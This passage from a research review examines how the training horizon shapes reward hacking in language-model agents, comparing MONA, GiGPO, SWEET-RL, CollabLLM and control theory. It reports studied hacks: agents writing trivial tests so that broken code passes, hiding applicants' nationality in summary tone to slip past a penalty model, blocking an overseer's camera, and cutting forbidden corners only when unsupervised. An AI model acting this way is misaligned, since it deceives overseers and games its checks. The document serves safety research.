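*ProCAP* (2026) objects that giving every turn the same credit rewards harmful turns in successful attempts and penalizes useful ones in failed attempts, but these errors tend to cancel over many attempts. If a pointless file search appears as often in failures as in successes, training raises and lowers its probability about equally. A step that helps appears more often in successes, so its probability tends to rise.

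Rewarding only the final outcome makes training noisy. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment (working out which actions deserve the credit for a result), estimates that with 100 turns and one yes-or-no reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than in single-turn reasoning. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) attributes part of the problem to routine turns, which add variation to the updates but no useful signal on average. If all attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the outcome.

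### Turn scores that come from outcomes

Researchers have responded to this noise by trying to find out which turns mattered. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) tested ArCHer, an early example for language models, on games such as Twenty Questions. The model has up to twenty questions to find a hidden word from a list of 157, and loses a point for every turn on which it doesn't find the word.

ArCHer uses a critic, a second model that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic learns $Q(s,a)$, the return expected after asking question $a$ in state $s$, by adjusting it toward

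$$r + \gamma V(s'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the state after the answer, and $V(s')$ is the critic's estimate of the return from there. In this way, information about the end of the game moves back one turn at a time until it reaches the first question. The language model then gets a single score for each question, equal to its advantage $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, and trains on that score as it would in RLHF.

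ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 samples to bring its average score just above −17. PPO, a standard algorithm that here treated each token as an action, needed more than 100,000 to reach the same score.

ArCHer updates the language model by training each question on one score, which already includes the critic's estimate of everything later. The update alone would look myopic, so to find the optimization horizon we also have to know where the scores come from.

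*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two stages more completely. Its 8-billion-parameter model wrote small programs for a simulated user, whose first description of each program left out important details. The model had up to 10 rounds to ask about them and submit its code. It then got a reward of 1 if the code passed all ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise, with no discount.

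The critic learned from pairs of conversations about the same task, one with a better outcome than the other. It used the Bradley–Terry formula from RLHF, but applied it to the sum of a conversation's turn scores instead of the score of a single response. To predict which conversation had the better outcome, it had to give high scores to turns that tend to occur in successful conversations. It also had access to a reference solution, which the model in training did not. The second stage required no further conversations. At each turn, the model wrote 16 candidate replies, the critic ranked them, and training pushed the model toward replies in the top half and away from those in the bottom half.

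| Training method | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| No further training | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2% |
| Preferring whole conversations with better outcomes | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL without the reference solution | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

The critic helped only when it was given the reference solution. Without that solution, training on scores for individual turns worked less well than comparing whole conversations.

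Zhou and colleagues also tried a scorer that wasn't trained on outcomes. They used an ordinary language model, with access to the reference solution, to pick the best of several candidate replies at each turn. This helped a little, but the length and format of a reply easily skewed the model's judgement of how useful it was. The model had only 8 billion parameters, so a stronger one might do much better. Still, myopic training relies on this kind of judgement, and here a critic trained on outcomes was clearly better at it.

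*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, which scores individual turns without a critic. When an agent attempts a task eight times, it often returns to the same state, such as the same page of search results. GiGPO compares the discounted returns (γ = 0.95) that followed each action taken from that state to calculate a step-level advantage. It then adds this to the ordinary GRPO advantage for the whole attempt.

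The paper illustrates this with an online shopping task; the turn numbers here are invented. In one attempt, the agent clicks the wrong item at turn 2, goes back, clicks the right one at turn 4 and completes the purchase at turn 6 for a reward of 10. In another, it clicks "Next Page" from the same search results and never finds the item. The discounted returns are 8.1 for the wrong item, 9.0 for the right one and 0 for the next page. Subtracting their average of 5.7 gives advantages of +2.4, +3.3 and −5.7. The wrong click still gets positive credit, but less than the right one. With γ = 1 the two would get equal credit, so the discount helps to identify the detour.

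With a 7-billion-parameter model, GiGPO succeeded on 90.2% of simulated household tasks, compared with 77.6% for GRPO, and on 75.2% of shopping tasks, compared with 66.1%. In a test with a smaller model, removing either half of the credit made the results clearly worse. Feng and colleagues used the same discount, γ, in both environments, so these results don't show how success depends on it.

GiGPO's horizon is also longer than γ = 0.95 alone would give. The first step of a 50-step task gets only 8% of the final reward in its step-level return, but it also gets undiscounted credit for the whole attempt. If no state repeats, as might happen in a messier environment, the step-level part disappears and GiGPO reduces to GRPO.

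Newer methods find the important turns in other ways. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) lists several, including learned estimates of progress and feedback from a language model judge. But finer credit doesn't necessarily shorten the horizon. *ProCAP*, for instance, requires turn scores to leave the reward for the episode's outcome intact. Process reward models may not shorten the horizon either when developers compute their step scores from outcomes. To come close to MONA, a method would have to drop the credit for the final result and take its turn scores from an overseer who hasn't seen that result.

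### CollabLLM and its look-ahead window

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) does limit the horizon, though it does so to save computation. The researchers wanted chatbots to ask useful questions instead of guessing what the user meant. To score a reply, they have another language model play the user and continue the conversation for up to $w$ more turns. The reward is based on the whole conversation, including these simulated turns. It combines success at the task, a penalty for making the user read and write too much, and a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

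With $w = 0$, the reward covers only the conversation up to and including the reply. If each turn is a step, this corresponds to M = 1, and $w = 2$ corresponds to M = 3. Nothing after the window counts toward the reward, not even through a value estimate.

One of their examples shows how the length of the window affects the reward. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A provides code immediately but guesses wrong about details of what the user wants. Reply B asks about those details first. A language model that rates replies for helpfulness rates A higher, because it looks more complete. If only correct code counts, both replies score zero, since A's code is wrong and B has none. The full reward with $w = 0$ is slightly higher for B. With a longer window, B scores much higher, especially at $w = 2$ and $w = 3$, because by then the user has answered and the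 chatbot has written the right code.

Wu and colleagues trained models with windows of 1, 2 and 3 turns on a document-editing task, and compared them with models trained on three kinds of immediate reward. All three windows did better than the immediate rewards, and longer windows generally improved both the documents and the efficiency of the conversations. The researchers recommended a window of 2 turns as a good balance between these gains and the computation needed to simulate more turns.

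This test directly examines the optimization horizon in language-model training, but it covers only one task with a simulated user, and it measured performance without checking for reward hacks. Some hacks would be possible even within the window. In the versions that trained during the simulations, the model also wrote its own later replies, so one reply could earn credit for setting up the next.

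The results give some reason to worry about the proxy. In document editing, the rating for interactivity rose from 62 for the best untrained baseline to 92 for one version of CollabLLM, while the similarity of the finished document to the target rose only from 35.0 to 36.8. Since a similar rating was part of the training reward, the large gain in interactivity is weaker evidence that the model improved. But in a study with 201 participants, CollabLLM increased user satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model.

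Looking ahead taught the model when a question might help, but the model also learned to ask too often. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the original model. On unambiguous questions, it gave a direct answer only 72% of the time, down from 90%. In a later comparison, *CollabSciReM* (2026) found that CollabLLM's training did not improve accuracy on a set of difficult science questions, which stayed at the original model's 22.7%.

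### Episode lengths in published training

The horizon of a full-horizon method is as long as its episodes, and these vary a great deal.

| Set-up | Longest episode or window | When the reward arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MONA's language-model tasks | 2 steps | After each step |
| ArCHer, Twenty Questions | 20 questions | After each question |
| SWEET-RL, programming | 10 rounds | At the end |
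| GiGPO, shopping | 15 steps | At the end, apart from small penalties for invalid actions |
| GiGPO, household tasks | 50 steps | At the end, apart from small penalties for invalid actions |
| CollabLLM | 3 turns after the reply | At the end of the simulated window |

*Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), a successor to GiGPO, kept the 50-step limit for household tasks. For agent training in general, *From Reasoning to Agentic* gives 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to a million tokens per episode. Single-turn reasoning training typically involves 1,000 to 10,000 tokens.

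Most of the set-ups in the table are academic-scale experiments on open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The papers by researchers at Google and Meta also describe experiments, and don't give the episode lengths, reward timing or discounting used to train the companies' commercial agents.

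## How far can a good estimate of the future replace a long horizon?

In principle, an agent with an exact estimate of everything beyond its horizon can optimize one step at a time and do as well as an agent that optimizes the whole episode. If the estimate is only roughly right, the agent loses some reward, and a longer horizon limits the loss. Control engineers have studied this trade-off for decades, and much of what they found carries over to MONA, where the overseer's approval serves as the estimate. But they measure success by the stated reward, and Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for tasks where that reward may be wrong.

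### Planning a few steps, acting once, planning again

Receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, steers a machine or an industrial process by repeatedly making short plans. Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, traces the idea to 1963 and its early successes to chemical plants in the 1970s. The controller uses a model that predicts how the system will respond to each action. It measures the current state, works out the best sequence of N actions, and carries out only the first. Then it measures the state again and makes a new N-step plan.

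Engineers usually minimize costs instead of maximizing rewards, which amounts to the same thing with the sign reversed. At each step, the controller looks for the actions $u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}$ that minimize

$$\sum_{j=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_j,u_j) + F(x_N).$$

Here $x_j$ is the state after $j$ steps, and $\ell$ is the cost of a single step. $F$ is the terminal cost, an estimate of the total cost after the plan ends.

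Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the game-playing program AlphaZero has the same structure. It searches many moves ahead, and a neural network then evaluates the positions it reaches. Training also produces a player that can pick moves without searching, but the program plays much better when it searches.

A small example shows how the terminal cost and the horizon can substitute for each other. Suppose a machine's deviation from its target, $x$, doubles at every step without correction. The controller's correction $u$ makes the next deviation $2x + u$, and each step costs $x^2 + u^2$. By the standard formula for such systems, given in Bertsekas, the best policy cuts the deviation to 38% of its previous size at every step, and its total cost from $x$ onward is about $4.24x^2$.

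| Steps planned | Terminal cost | Deviation left after each step | Total cost, compared with the best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | 200% | Unlimited |
| 2 | None | 100% | Unlimited |
| 3 | None | 50% | 2.3% higher |
| 4 | None | 40% | 0.05% higher |
| 1 | $3x^2$ | 50% | 2.3% higher |
| 1 | $4.24x^2$ | 38% | Equal |
| 1 | $10x^2$ | 18% | 5% higher |

When the controller plans one step ahead with no terminal cost, it does nothing, because a correction adds to the cost now and only helps at the next step. Planning three steps ahead fixes this, and so does planning one step ahead with a terminal cost of $3x^2$. These two controllers behave identically because $3x^2$ is the cost of the last two steps of the longer plan.

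### Two routes to stability

Engineers first want a controller to be stable, meaning that it brings the system to its target and keeps it there. One way to guarantee this is to choose a suitable terminal cost. Wherever a plan may end, the controller must have some action $u$ available that leads to a state $x'$ with

$$F(x') \le F(x) - \ell(x,u).$$

The action must lower the estimated future cost by at least the cost of the action itself, and it must keep the system within the region where plans may end. Grüne says a 2000 survey by Mayne and colleagues was probably the first to develop these conditions systematically.

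To see why this works, suppose the controller has just carried out the first action of a plan. It could keep the rest of that plan and add the action $u$ at the end. By the condition above, the cost of this extended plan is at most the cost of the old plan minus the cost of the step just taken. The controller's new plan is at least as good as the extended one, so each step lowers the planned cost by at least the cost of that step. Since every step taken while the system is away from the target has a positive cost, the system has to approach the target.

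The condition also means that $F$ never underestimates the cost the controller can achieve from a state. Jadbabaie, Yu and Hauser, in *Unconstrained receding-horizon control of nonlinear systems*, likewise say that the terminal cost should, roughly, be an upper bound on the true cost. In the example, any terminal cost of at least $4.24x^2$ meets the condition, so $10x^2$ guarantees stability at every horizon. The terminal cost of $3x^2$ doesn't meet it, but the controller is still stable, so the condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary.

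Engineers can also use the actual cost of some existing stable policy as the terminal cost. Bertsekas calls this rollout and shows that the resulting controller is stable however few steps it looks ahead. The existing policy doesn't have to be very good.

The other route is to plan far enough ahead. *On the stability of receding horizon control with a general terminal cost* (Jadbabaie and Hauser, 2005) proves that, for the nonlinear systems it studies, a long enough finite horizon guarantees stability with no terminal cost or with any terminal cost that is never negative. The system in the example needs only three steps, but Grüne's formula for a horizon that is certain to suffice gives six.

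### What an imperfect estimate costs

A stable controller may still be wasteful. Lowrey, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, give limits on how much return an agent loses when its estimate of the future is wrong. Let ε be the largest gap, in any state, between the estimate and the optimal value function, which gives the return of the best possible policy. An agent that looks one step ahead loses at most

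$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

compared with the best policy, and for some problems it loses exactly this much. The 2 is there because the estimate can be too high by ε for a bad action and too low by ε for a good one. The rest of the formula adds up the discounted cost of making that mistake at every step. For an agent that plans $H$ steps ahead, their limit is

$$\frac{2\gamma^H\varepsilon}{1-\gamma^H}.$$

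Their proof only works if the agent carries out all $H$ steps of a plan before making another. But receding-horizon controllers, including the one in their paper, replan after every step, so they can make a new mistake at every step instead of once every $H$ steps.

We can get a limit for this case from the one-step formula. As Bertsekas explains, planning $H$ steps ahead is equivalent to planning one step ahead with a better estimate, which comes from planning the other $H-1$ steps. Each of those steps shrinks the largest possible error by a factor of γ, so the better estimate is wrong by at most $\gamma^{H-1}\varepsilon$. Putting this into the one-step formula gives $2\gamma^H\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the limits are:

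| Steps planned (H) | Largest loss, finishing each plan | Largest loss, replanning after every step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 6.97 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 2.43 |

The replanning agent can actually do this badly. Suppose its plan begins with a detour that sacrifices reward to reach a state, $H$ steps away, whose value the estimate overstates. One step later, another overrated state comes within reach at the new end of the horizon, and a new detour looks better than finishing the old one. If this keeps happening, the agent loses reward at every step and never completes a detour.

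If each reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 10 in total at γ = 0.9. An error of 1 is then a tenth of the full range, and a limit of 18 on the loss guarantees nothing, because the loss can't exceed 10. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, a replanning agent would need an estimate within 0.06 of the truth at $H=1$ but only within 0.41 at $H=20$, an error about seven times as large.

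These limits describe the worst case, and typical losses can be much smaller. In *Performance Bounds of Model Predictive Control*, Li, Karapetyan and colleagues (2022) confirmed that limits of this kind can be too pessimistic for control problems. For systems like the machine in the example, they proved a limit that depends on the square of the error, so a small error causes very little loss. Even the terminal cost of $10x^2$, more than double the true value, added only 5% to the total cost. Bertsekas also notes that with a finite number of states and actions and a discount factor below 1, a long enough look-ahead gives an optimal policy no matter how bad the terminal estimate is.

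Lowrey and colleagues tested the combination of short-horizon planning and a learned value function on a simulated human figure that had to stand up from the floor. The reward increased with the height of its hips. When the figure planned over a short horizon without a value for the final state, it quickly sat up and then got stuck, because it couldn't find the longer series of movements needed to stand. With a learned value function at the end of each plan, it learned to stand consistently. The researchers then removed all rewards along the way and had the figure plan 64 steps ahead (about half a second) using only the learned value of the final state. It still rose from the floor. But it did poorly when it used the same value function to choose one step at a time. The value function was accurate enough to guide a half-second plan but not to replace planning.

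All of this assumes that the agent can predict the results of its actions. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) adds model error to the calculation and concludes that looking further ahead helps when the value function is a bigger source of error than the model. *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) uses a limit of the same form and adds a term for the planner failing to find the best plan.

### Approval as a terminal value

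In MONA's M-step objective, approval comes at the end of the window, where a controller has its terminal cost. Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about the case M = 1. Suppose first that approval equals the discounted value of the next state under the best possible policy, $r^A(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v^*(s')]$, where $v^*$ is the optimal value function. This function satisfies

$$v^*(s) = \max_a \big( r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v^*(s')] \big).$$

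A MONA agent maximizes the expression in brackets, so for the action it picks, $v^*(s)$ equals the reward it gets now plus the discounted value $v^*$ of the next state. Applying this equality at every later state until the episode ends, when no future value remains, shows that the agent's expected return is $v^*(s)$, and training with M = 1 is then optimal.

Now suppose that approval comes from the value function $v_e$ of an expert who may make mistakes. If the agent copied the expert's action, its reward plus the discounted value of the next state would equal $v_e(s)$. It picks the action with the highest total, so

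$$r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v_e(s')] \ge v_e(s).$$

Applying this at every later state shows that the agent's return is at least $v_e(s)$, so the agent does at least as well as the expert. Bertsekas's rollout improves on an existing policy in the same way.

The agent can do better than the expert by choosing, in every state, the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. This corrects the expert's mistakes one at a time. But if a shortcut takes two unusual moves and the expert would never make the second, the first has no value once the expert takes over, so the agent doesn't learn it. A multi-step reward hack has the same structure, so this limit on what the agent can discover also makes it safer.

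Real approval won't exactly match anyone's value function. The proof for the expert still works if approval comes from any estimate $h$ that never exceeds the best available total of present reward and discounted next estimate:

$$h(s) \le \max_a \big( r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')] \big).$$

This is the engineers' condition on the terminal cost with the sign reversed. It requires that the overseer not overestimate what the agent can achieve, and if it holds, the agent will earn at least as much as the overseer estimated. Suppose an agent can hand in a report at any time for a reward of 0.8, but the overseer always thinks that one more revision would make it worth 0.9. The agent keeps revising and never earns anything. In an episode with a fixed end, this overseer breaks the condition at the last step, where the estimate is still 0.9 but the agent can earn at most 0.8.

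*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, combines a short horizon with an estimate in a similar way. Given a rough guess $h$ of how valuable each state is, the method trains the agent on the reward

$$r(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')]$$

and lowers the discount factor from γ to λγ. (This λ is unrelated to the one in advantage estimation.) Setting λ to 0 gives one-step training with $h$ as approval, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary reinforcement learning. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the rule-of-thumb horizon falls from 100 steps to about 9. If $h$ is the optimal value function, the best policy stays the same for every λ.

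Farquhar and colleagues note that this is formally similar to MONA but has a different purpose, since Cheng and colleagues want the agent to explore and learn more efficiently. Building $h$ from the results of earlier episodes is fine for that purpose, but in MONA it could bring back the reward hacks that the short horizon was supposed to prevent.

### When the best estimate approves the hack

The optimality result is less reassuring when the agent can hack the reward. In the grid world with the camera, the honest route earns 0.96 points over the episode, and blocking the camera to push in both boxes earns 1.89. The optimal value function includes the reward for the second box, so using it as approval would give the first step of the hack a total of 1.89. An agent with M = 1 would then learn the hack as surely as one trained on the whole episode.

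Now suppose approval comes from the value function of an honest expert, who would push in only one box even if someone else had already blocked the camera. On the route of the hack, this box goes in at step 7, so the first step gets a total of at most 0.93, and the agent takes the honest route. (Farquhar and colleagues used the value function of a well-behaved policy for approval in this environment, and then added noise to it to see how much inaccuracy the agent could tolerate.)

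By the engineers' measure, the honest expert's value function is badly wrong, at least 0.96 points below the optimal value after the first step of the hack. Here this error protects the designers, because the optimal value includes a reward they never meant to give. The theorem about experts is more useful for safety than the one about optimal approval, because it only guarantees that the agent will match a policy people already understand. Neither theorem rules out that the agent will beat the expert in a way nobody wants.

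A longer horizon makes a controller less sensitive to errors in its terminal cost. It also makes a trained agent less sensitive to its overseer's approval, whether the overseer is mistaken or has a good reason to object. With M = 11 in the grid world, the overseer has no future left to judge, so even the honest expert's approval can't stop the hack.

### Differences between controllers and trained agents

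The tables above also assume discounting, but nearly all language model training uses γ = 1. The factor $\gamma^H$ then stays at 1, so looking further ahead no longer shrinks the error. A longer window helps only because it reaches the end of the episode from more of the steps. For an episode of T steps and a window of M steps, the same reasoning limits the total loss to $2\varepsilon(T-M)$, because each of the first T − M decisions relies on the estimate and can lose up to 2ε. With T = 20 and ε = 1, the limit is 38 at M = 1, 20 at M = 10 and zero at M = 20, so a window half as long as the episode removes only about half of the possible loss.

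Even this assumes that the agent finds the best actions for every window. A controller can do this in principle, because it solves a new planning problem in each state. Training has to fit one neural network to all states, and Lowrey and colleagues caution that a single network may be unable to optimize $H$ steps ahead from all of them at once.

A controller also keeps planning while it is in use. If something unexpected happens, it measures the new state and uses its model and terminal cost to find a new plan. In MONA, the horizon and the overseer's approval only shape training, and the network then acts on what it has learned. Christiano's approval-directed agent is closer to a receding-horizon controller because it compares the available actions when it acts.

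## How do reward hacking and performance change as the horizon grows?

Farquhar and colleagues found that a longer horizon generally raises the measured reward and makes reward hacking more likely. Its effect on useful work, meaning what the designers wanted, depends on approval. When approval is accurate, an agent trained with a one-step horizon (M = 1) already does the job, and a longer horizon mainly adds hacking. When approval is poor or missing, the agent needs a longer horizon to do the job at all, so useful work improves with M until the agent hacks the reward instead. Most of this evidence comes from one small grid world. The team's language-model tasks have only two steps, so the team could compare only M = 1 and the full horizon there.

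### Two-step tasks with a language model

For both tasks, the team trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with ordinary reinforcement learning and, separately, with MONA, using the same rewards for both methods.

In the coding exercise, the researchers ran each method ten times with different random seeds. For the first 300 to 400 training updates, both agents got better at programming. By about update 500, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on programs that returned a constant. It scored highly on its own tests and badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. It scored lower on its own tests overall, but did much better on the held-back ones. It had also tried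 the hack during training, which didn't reinforce it.

Some details of the set-up strengthened the incentive for this hack. The test-writing score counted for only a tenth as much as the program's score, so under ordinary training the reward for the first step depended mostly on the program's later score. The program also lost 0.002 points per character. Returning the list unsorted saved eight characters, or 0.016 points, and Farquhar and colleagues think this penalty made the hack particularly strong. The same penalty discouraged a single-step hack that they describe in their blog post. The MONA agent sometimes wrote a long series of if-statements that looked up the answer to each test, but the extra length made this a poor strategy.

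In the loan task, the agent read a made-up application, summarized it, and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A second model penalized any reference to nationality in the summary. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. The researchers built the data so that the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while the applicant's cash flow (income minus expenses) indicated that decision only 70% of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the researchers wanted it to stop there. In five runs with different seeds, the agent given ordinary training scored well above 0.4 and drew almost no penalties, because it had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the summary was favorable and cited a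 very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary became negative and cited very little disposable income. Swapping nationalities sharply lowered this agent's score, which confirms that its decisions depended on them. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the swap made no difference.

The penalty had surprisingly little to do with this. In one experiment the team accidentally reversed its sign, so the agent earned points for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in its tone. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began, and that this shaped which strategies it tried. The pressure to pass on the information came from the reward for the decision, which only ordinary training carried back to the summary. (Tests with a frozen decision-maker suggest that a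 slanted summary was enough at first, and that the agent later learned to read its own slant better.)

The researchers designed both tasks to include a hack that earned high reward, so the results don't show how often such hacks arise in ordinary work. They do show that the horizon alone can determine whether a given set of rewards leads to hacking. In both tasks, the agent also didn't have to learn an unusual first step from approval. Even before training, the model's tests were mostly correct, though rather narrow, and a fair loan decision required only a neutral summary. In a task where later success depends on an unusual first step, weak approval would probably reduce performance more.

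### Every horizon from 1 to 50

The team studied horizons between myopic and outcome-based training in Camera Dropbox, the environment on which the earlier example with boxes and a camera was based. It has a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. As before, the agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step, and the hack is to block the camera first so that it can earn a point for a second box.

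The researchers wrote a corrected reward that gives 1 point for the first box and takes 1 away for the second. The agent never sees this reward. They worked out the best policy for it and used that policy's value function as approval. They then computed the agent's policy by value iteration for every M from 1 to 50 and recorded how often the agent pushed in no box, one box or two across different starting positions.

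These outcomes form three regions along the scale. At short horizons, the agent may fail because neither reward nor approval guides it to the hole. At longer horizons, it pushes in a single box, as intended. At still longer horizons, the reward for a second box falls within the horizon, so the agent blocks the camera. With exact approval, the agent behaves as intended from M = 1, so there is no first region, and hacking becomes more common as M grows. The horizon at which the agent switches to the hack depends on where the boxes start, because the hack takes fewer steps when they are closer to the hole.

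The team next made approval less accurate by adding normally distributed random errors to the value function, with a standard deviation, ε, of 0.3, 0.4 or 0.9. Even 0.3 is large in this environment, because under the honest policy a move toward the goal is worth only about 0.02 points more than a move away from it (two steps at 0.01 each). If the errors for the two resulting states are independent, an agent with M = 1 will prefer the better move only about 52% of the time at ε = 0.3. The agent can still avoid most serious mistakes. A move that makes the task impossible lowers the honest value by about 1 point, so the agent will avoid it about 99% of the time at ε = 0.3 and 78% at ε = 0.9.

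As the errors grew, the agent began to fail at longer horizons too, so it needed a larger M to perform well. Farquhar and colleagues report that even with large errors, they could find a horizon that gave strong performance without any hacking. This is the best direct evidence that a middle setting can beat both extremes, at least when the overseer is unreliable. But they could find that horizon only because they knew what the hack was and could count how often it occurred. A designer worried about unknown hacks can see the failures at short horizons but may not see the hacking at long ones.

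The team also removed approval. At M = 1, the agent received only the penalty for each step unless it was a single push away from the hole, so it needed a larger M to solve the task. Once it could solve the task, it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval, so bad approval can be worse for safety than none. Farquhar and colleagues take the result as support for their view that the short horizon prevents multi-step hacks and approval makes the agent competent.

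On larger grids, both the intended behavior and the hack take more steps, so both need a longer horizon. The regions keep the same order but shift along the scale, which means that a horizon that works well on one grid can be too short for a larger one. (When the team made only the hack longer, by requiring more boxes to block the camera, longer horizons became safe.)

The middle of the sweep may be less reliable because the sweep used the version from the appendix, which adds approval at every step of the window instead of only at the end. This would hardly matter if approval measured how much each action improves the agent's prospects, because the improvements along a route add up to the difference between its end and its start. But here approval is a value function, which measures how good the prospects are, so an agent that is one push away from finishing can gain by waiting. With M =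 2, finishing immediately earns 0.99. Waiting one step first earns 1.97, which is the sum of −0.01 for waiting, 0.99 in approval for a state from which the agent can still finish, and 0.99 for finishing. Delay can't have dominated in the experiment, since agents did complete the task at horizons above 1, but the boundaries between the regions might lie elsewhere under the published formula.

This could also help explain why very noisy approval led to more hacking than no approval. Blocking the camera makes the episode longer, and if every step brings some approval, a longer episode offers more chances to collect mistakenly high approval. The team didn't test this explanation.

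### Neural networks and a small follow-up

Value iteration calculates the best policy exactly, which is possible only in tiny environments. The team also used PPO to train neural networks on Camera Dropbox, with ten trials at M = 1 (MONA) and ten at the full horizon (ordinary training). The networks learned to push in one box under MONA and to block the camera under ordinary training.

In another experiment, the researchers took a network that always hacked and continued training it with MONA. It unlearned the hack and learned the intended behavior in about as many steps as a new network needed. Because this network had already found the hack, MONA's success can't be explained merely by a short horizon keeping the agent from finding it. The change must come from what training rewards.

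In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, the independent researcher Nathan Heath took the final rates for the two methods from data that the DeepMind team released. He didn't repeat those training runs, so his figures quantify the original result but don't replicate it. He also ran much smaller experiments in which a learned model supplied the approval.

| Training | Approval | Steps of training | Hacking | Intended behavior |
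| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary (released data) | None | About 1,000,000 | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA (released data) | Exact | About 1,000,000 | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA (Heath's best run) | Learned | 1,536 | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Learned approval is closer to what a real overseer could offer, because nobody has an exact value function for an honest policy in a complicated task. Heath trained two simple classifiers on sample episodes. One estimated the probability of the intended behavior after a given action, and the other the probability of a hack. The agent's reward was the first estimate minus the second.

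None of Heath's runs with learned approval showed strong reward hacking, but this is almost no evidence that learned approval is safe, because the runs were so short. They lasted 768 to 3,072 steps, enough for only about 15 to 61 full-length episodes, while the original runs had room for about 20,000. To hack, an agent has to move a box in front of the camera, push the other box into the hole and then push the first one in too. An agent that rarely gets even one box into the hole is very unlikely to do all of this, whatever its training rewards. Looking only at successful episodes doesn't solve this, because a barely trained agent is much more likely to push one box in by chance than to complete the full hack.

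Ordinary training for the same number of steps would be a useful comparison. If it also produced no hacks, the short run would explain the result. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and that his classifiers may have been too weak to train any coherent behavior. He also ran most configurations only once. With a longer run, the agent might learn the intended behavior or start to hack, and the existing results don't show which is more likely.

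### A longer horizon can make things worse

The three regions might suggest that designers can treat the horizon as a dial, turning it up for performance and down for safety. Farquhar and colleagues think this is a reasonable rule of thumb, but they show that it can fail. In their counterexample, an agent chooses between an upper and a lower path and then collects rewards for three steps. With M = 1, it takes the upper path and earns 91 in total. With M = 2, it takes the lower path and earns −91. The following rewards would produce this result:

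| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum seen with M = 1 | Sum seen with M = 2 | Sum seen with M = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

With M = 3, the window covers the whole episode and the agent goes back to the upper path. Perfect optimization over the full horizon always gives the highest measured return, but lengthening the horizon only partway can lower it. The agent with M = 1 did well by luck, because the path that looked better at first was also better in the end.

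Camera Dropbox has no such trap, because the only thing that lowers its measured reward is a small penalty for each step. Real tasks can have one. A software agent that skips documentation might lose a little approval now, finish the next few features sooner, and then lose weeks when someone has to change the code. A medium horizon would include the time saved but leave out the weeks lost. So acceptable test results at M = 1 and at the full horizon don't show that the settings between them are acceptable too.

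Farquhar and colleagues say this is why they can't easily prove general statements about how the horizon affects reward or safety. Any such statement needs strong assumptions about the environments the agent will face.

### Language models in longer episodes

A direct test for language models would be to train the same model on the same long task at several horizons and compare the measured reward with a hidden score. CollabLLM varied the horizon but didn't check for hacks. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) measured hacks over episodes of up to 50 steps, all with the horizon at its full length.

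The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters on text versions of small grid worlds. They trained each model with GRPO on an observed reward and tracked a hidden reward for the behavior they wanted. In one environment, a short route to the goal crosses a forbidden area, and crossing it lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model scored −62.5 on both rewards. After more than 100 training steps, it scored about 40 on the observed reward and 25 on the hidden one. Training therefore made the model much better at the task but taught it to take the short route when no supervisor was present.

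Çağatan and Zhao tried to prevent the hack by replacing GRPO with the finer-grained GiGPO and by giving the model its last ten steps instead of two. Neither change worked. However, these changes don't test a shorter horizon, because GiGPO still has a full horizon and a longer history only adds information about past steps.

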